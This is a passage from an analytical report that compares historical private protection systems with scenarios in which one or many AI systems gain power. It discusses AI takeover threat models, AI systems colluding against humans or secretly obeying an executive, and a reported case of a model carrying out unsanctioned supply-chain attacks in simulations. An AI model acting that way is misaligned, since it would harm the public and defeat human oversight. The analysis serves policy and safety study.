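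The games are also small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real society of agents would need many members with their own objectives, acting independently under shared rules, and that none exists yet.

A more serious limit is that no agent in these games uses real force. The program enforces the rules, so Skaperdas's problem of who enforces a contract for protection hardly arises. In *Artificial Leviathan* the program binds subordinates once they submit, and in *The Delegation Dilemma* it guarantees that delegates can leave. No centre can attack a rival or forcibly stop a member from leaving, so the survival of several centres is weak evidence against Lane and Tilly's argument from force.

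A more informative game would let groups fight each other and vary two rules separately: whether members can leave, and whether doubling a group's size doubles or quadruples its strength. It would support Lane if one group took over only when strength quadrupled, and Friedman if the right to leave prevented a takeover even then.

The results on exploitation probably carry over better than those on the number of centres. Luna's centres took nearly all the gains from cooperation even though they could not punish anyone for leaving. A protector that could threaten customers who leave would presumably have even less reason to treat its customers well.

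## Which historical conditions hold for AI

Several writers hope that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as independent protectors sometimes did. They draw on anthropology, cybersecurity and constitutional history. This report adds the comparisons below with Iceland, Sicily, Somalia, Russia and the guilds.

### Proposals for many AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes an "AI Leviathan", a collective to which many AI systems give up some power in return for protection and order. Hendrycks models it on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy, a group whose members unite against anyone who tries to rule them. Weapons helped humans do this, because a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one.

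Hendrycks acknowledges that his proposed collective of AI systems would be useless if one system were stronger than the rest combined, and he notes that power is often very concentrated. He adds that AI systems may be hard to destroy, and that systems that cooperate well might collude against humans, who would have little to offer them in return for loyalty. He still finds it plausible that a group of systems with different goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

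The Sicilian case suggests that a coalition can fail well before one member is stronger than the rest combined. The Corleonesi never had to face the other Palermo families at once. An AI system that could disable its rivals separately, or secretly win over some of them, might succeed in the same way.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) or several will shape the future. They call this the polarity problem. They tentatively think several would be safer. If one system in ten shared human values, a single winner would have a 10% chance of sharing them, while a large population would probably include some systems that did. But a long war among the systems could harm humans as bystanders.

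In their simplest model, the first system attacks the second as soon as it can. If A is the time needed to prepare an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and L how far the second system lags behind the first, one system wins when

A < L + D

In one example, the attack takes 100 units of time to prepare (A), the defence takes 50 (D), and work on the defence starts 51 units after work on the attack (L). If the units are days, the attack comes on day 100 and the defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If a resource shortage makes both preparations take 50% longer, the attack comes on day 150 and the defence is ready on day 126, so both systems survive.

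In another example, the expected lag is months and attack or defence takes only days, which makes a single winner at least 92% likely. This figure depends on the assumed times, which nobody has measured. The model also treats the first attack as decisive and rules out bargaining, whereas Russian gangs often bargained instead of fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that a leader could break any bargain later, though they accept that gains from trade might sometimes lead it to keep one. In their more complex versions of the model, systems are less likely to attack if there are many of them, if they have different weaknesses, or if none knows whether it is ahead.

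Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* favors voluntary cooperation among many systems over trying to build one with the right values. It cites the United States Constitution as a precedent because its designers set institutions against one another instead of trusting any of them. As long as every system is small compared with the rest, each gains from rules that let it trade with the others. According to the chapter, this can break down if one system grows to nearly the size of the rest of the world combined, a limit similar to Hendrycks's.

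Even a decentralised plan may need something like a dominant protector. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, describes an "active shield" against attacks with advanced nanotechnology, made up of automated monitors that watch one another and act at once against any that malfunction. The shield would maintain what the paper calls "an effective monopoly of force". Cowen counts final rulings rather than agencies, so he would treat the shield as one protector, even though no single person or company would control it.

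### Is attack cheaper than defence?

AI companies do not yet fight on their customers' behalf, but their models can break into computer networks, and customers can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how three OpenAI models performed against the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Unlike earlier ones, this network had no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the figures.

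| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. If we treat these as defence and attack times, defence takes far longer than attack, and in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model the first attacker wins even if its rival has no lag. But AI might secure a network much faster than people can. The test was also easier than a real attack. No security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. And breaking into a company's network falls far short of permanently disabling a rival AI, which may have copies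 in many places.

Some targets still withstand attacks by AI. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the top category.

Making flaws easier to find may help attackers first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is one in 20. But if both can find all 20, the defender can fix them all before releasing the program. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite researchers who expect this pattern in cybersecurity as both sides invest more.

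Cheap attacks alone do not lead to one protector, because small groups can afford them too. At $168 an attack, a capable model may work like Boehm's pistol. Lane's argument for consolidation requires a force's strength to grow faster than its size. AISI's test could not show whether this holds for AI, because it had one attacker and no active defender. A better test would set AI attackers against AI defenders and vary the computing power on each side. Lane's argument would apply if an attacker with ten times the defender's computing power nearly always won, while evenly matched sides usually held each other off.

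### Rivals a few months behind

A company pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers, so its cost per customer falls as it gains customers. Ahmad thought the same saving helped the Islamic courts in Mogadishu. High fixed costs also limit how many companies can compete, though not necessarily to one. Pirates needed expensive ships, and there were still about 30 crews.

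Rival AI developers have so far kept up with one another. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

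Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make entry easier still because a newcomer doesn't have to pay to train one. An ambitious Icelander, by contrast, had to obtain one of a fixed number of chieftaincies from someone who already held it. AISI found that open-weight models lagged the best models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, but warned that they might not match the best models' most recent jumps.

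However, a rival only a few months behind can be much weaker. GPT-5.6 first reached users in late June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's network. By late September, AISI was reporting on GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every completed run. A company three months behind could therefore have been unable to defend itself against an attack that the leader could carry out reliably.

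### How speed changes a lead

Iceland took about 70 years to go from its first district lordships to rule by the Norwegian king, while Mogadishu's courts drove out the warlords in about six months. AI may change faster than either. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

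The same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability as progress speeds up. The table assumes that a rival follows the leader's path exactly three months behind. The last row is hypothetical.

| Doubling time | How much longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

Cotra expects a widening of this kind if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Hendrycks speculates that several generations of AI could pass in minutes.

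Speed leaves less time for others to unite against the leader. But Sicily's bosses had about two years to unite against the Corleonesi and did not, so more time might not help if nobody wants to fight first. Speed also gives the leader less time to turn a temporary advantage into lasting control before its rivals catch up.

### When leaving is easy

Customers can switch AI companies far more easily than medieval merchants could switch ports. Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable". This ease of switching supports Friedman's hope that protectors will be restrained by their customers' ability to leave, although the agents in *The Delegation Dilemma* exploited one another even when victims left.

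Easy switching could also help one company dominate, for the reason Nozick gave. A second-best AI for drafting letters, like the second-best car in his example, is useful even if others have a better one. But Cotra expects people to need AI for protection from other AI, for example to find flaws in software, detect fraud or stop drones. If the best model finds 20 flaws in a program and the second-best finds 18, customers who rely on the second-best are exposed to attackers who use the best. They would have good reason to switch to the leader, and might end up with no alternative to it, like the traders who had financed Mogadishu's courts.

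Sharing what the best models find would weaken this pull, much as a common court helps small agencies survive. If every developer receives the full list of 20 flaws, it matters less whose model found them. A June 2026 US executive order took a step in this direction, according to Just Security, by setting up an "AI security clearinghouse" so that companies could voluntarily cooperate on finding and fixing software flaws.

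### Guards who cannot desert

Many earlier protectors depended on people who could refuse to serve them. When Mogadishu's warlords could not pay their gunmen, they lost them to the courts, and Icelandic farmers sometimes refused to follow a lord. AI could remove this check. Cotra worries about AI that is loyal to a chief executive instead of the government it supposedly serves. A ruler with such an AI would not have to persuade soldiers or officials to obey. AI companies still need engineers, who can resign, but the companies will need fewer of them if AI takes over the work.

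AI does not always obey either. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A ruler could not fully trust such guards, but their disobedience would not necessarily help his subjects. The warlords' gunmen, by contrast, joined a rival that the traders supported. Copies of the same model would presumably tend to disobey in similar circumstances, so a ruler might keep all his guards or lose them all at once.

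Cotra also suggests that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments if neither system was under human control. There would still appear to be two separate protectors, but the systems would be acting together, rather like the Corleonesi and their allies in other families.

### Networks without mountains

Distance kept many protectors apart, as it did in Sicily's lemon-growing valleys. A cyber attack can reach another continent almost as easily as a nearby target, so AI is closer to the age of atomic weapons as Lane described it, in which the natural monopoly on protection might cover the whole world.

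Differences between AI systems could partly replace distance. One attack may work against every system that runs on similar software, but an attacker has to prepare separately for systems with different weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect variety to make it more likely that several systems survive. They also warn that variety could make the systems harder to align with human interests, because a method that works on one may fail on another.

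Data centres, however, stand in particular countries, and governments can send police to them.

### AI companies answer to states

The largest difference from Iceland and Somalia is that AI companies operate under working governments. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Mythos 5 and Fable, according to PYMNTS), which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

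OpenAI complied with similar pressure that month. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to users the government had vetted, but objected to making such a process the long-term default. By contrast, no chieftain in Iceland in the 1230s had the power to make the great lords give up a weapon, even for three weeks.

The government's legal powers are uncertain. The executive order disclaims compulsory licensing, and Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block compulsory licensing without a supporting statute. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) replies in effect that the government got its way without a statute. But a company that challenged the government would do so in court and expect the ruling to bind both sides. American AI companies are therefore more like Russia's security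 firms in 2010, which needed state licences, than like chieftains. By Cowen's way of counting, the AI companies all answer to one protector.

Governments have less control over models that are already public. Khawam notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (the numbers that make it work), and that export controls then help only at certain chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Thorlin argues that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow path to regulating such models (*The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, 2026).

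The historical cases fit relations between states better than today's companies. The United States can order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it cannot give the same order to a Chinese company in China, and no court above the two countries can force either to obey. The Foresight Institute warns that a nuclear power that expects a rival to gain permanent control through AI has a reason to attack first, even if the expectation is wrong. The polarity model leaves out this danger. But by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's reasoning, nuclear retaliation should discourage attempts at domination, because it would make a failed attempt disastrous for the country that made it.

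The historical cases would also apply if AI systems escaped state control. A person cheated by one of these systems would then face the problem Skaperdas describes, that only a stronger protector can enforce a contract for protection.

### Could a company overpower a state?

A company might reach that point without its AI escaping. In Cotra's scenario, AI speeds up research so much that a lead of a few months makes one company's systems vastly more powerful than any other company's. The police and the army then need that company's AI to defend the country, so if the AI secretly obeys the chief executive, he controls both forces. Alternatively, the company doesn't sell its best AI and instead uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

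The Tudors tolerated the private armies of the Percy and Dacre families while they needed them, which is a partial precedent for a government relying on a private company for its defence. But the Crown had other sources of soldiers. A government that depended on one company would be closer to the position of the Mogadishu traders after the warlords had gone, when the traders had no alternative protector.

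The events of June 2026 show that the US government could still command the leading companies, which counts against the scenario for the present. They are weaker evidence that it could command a company with a much larger lead. Blocking a model's public release does not by itself stop the company from using it internally, and could widen the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can buy. Whether that happened in June depends on what Anthropic was still allowed to do with the models internally.

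Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would check both. The first rule would keep customers and rivals from falling far behind, but it could also put dangerous abilities on the market sooner, which was the government's stated worry about Fable. She also considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but notes that a tighter race leaves each less time to make its systems safe.
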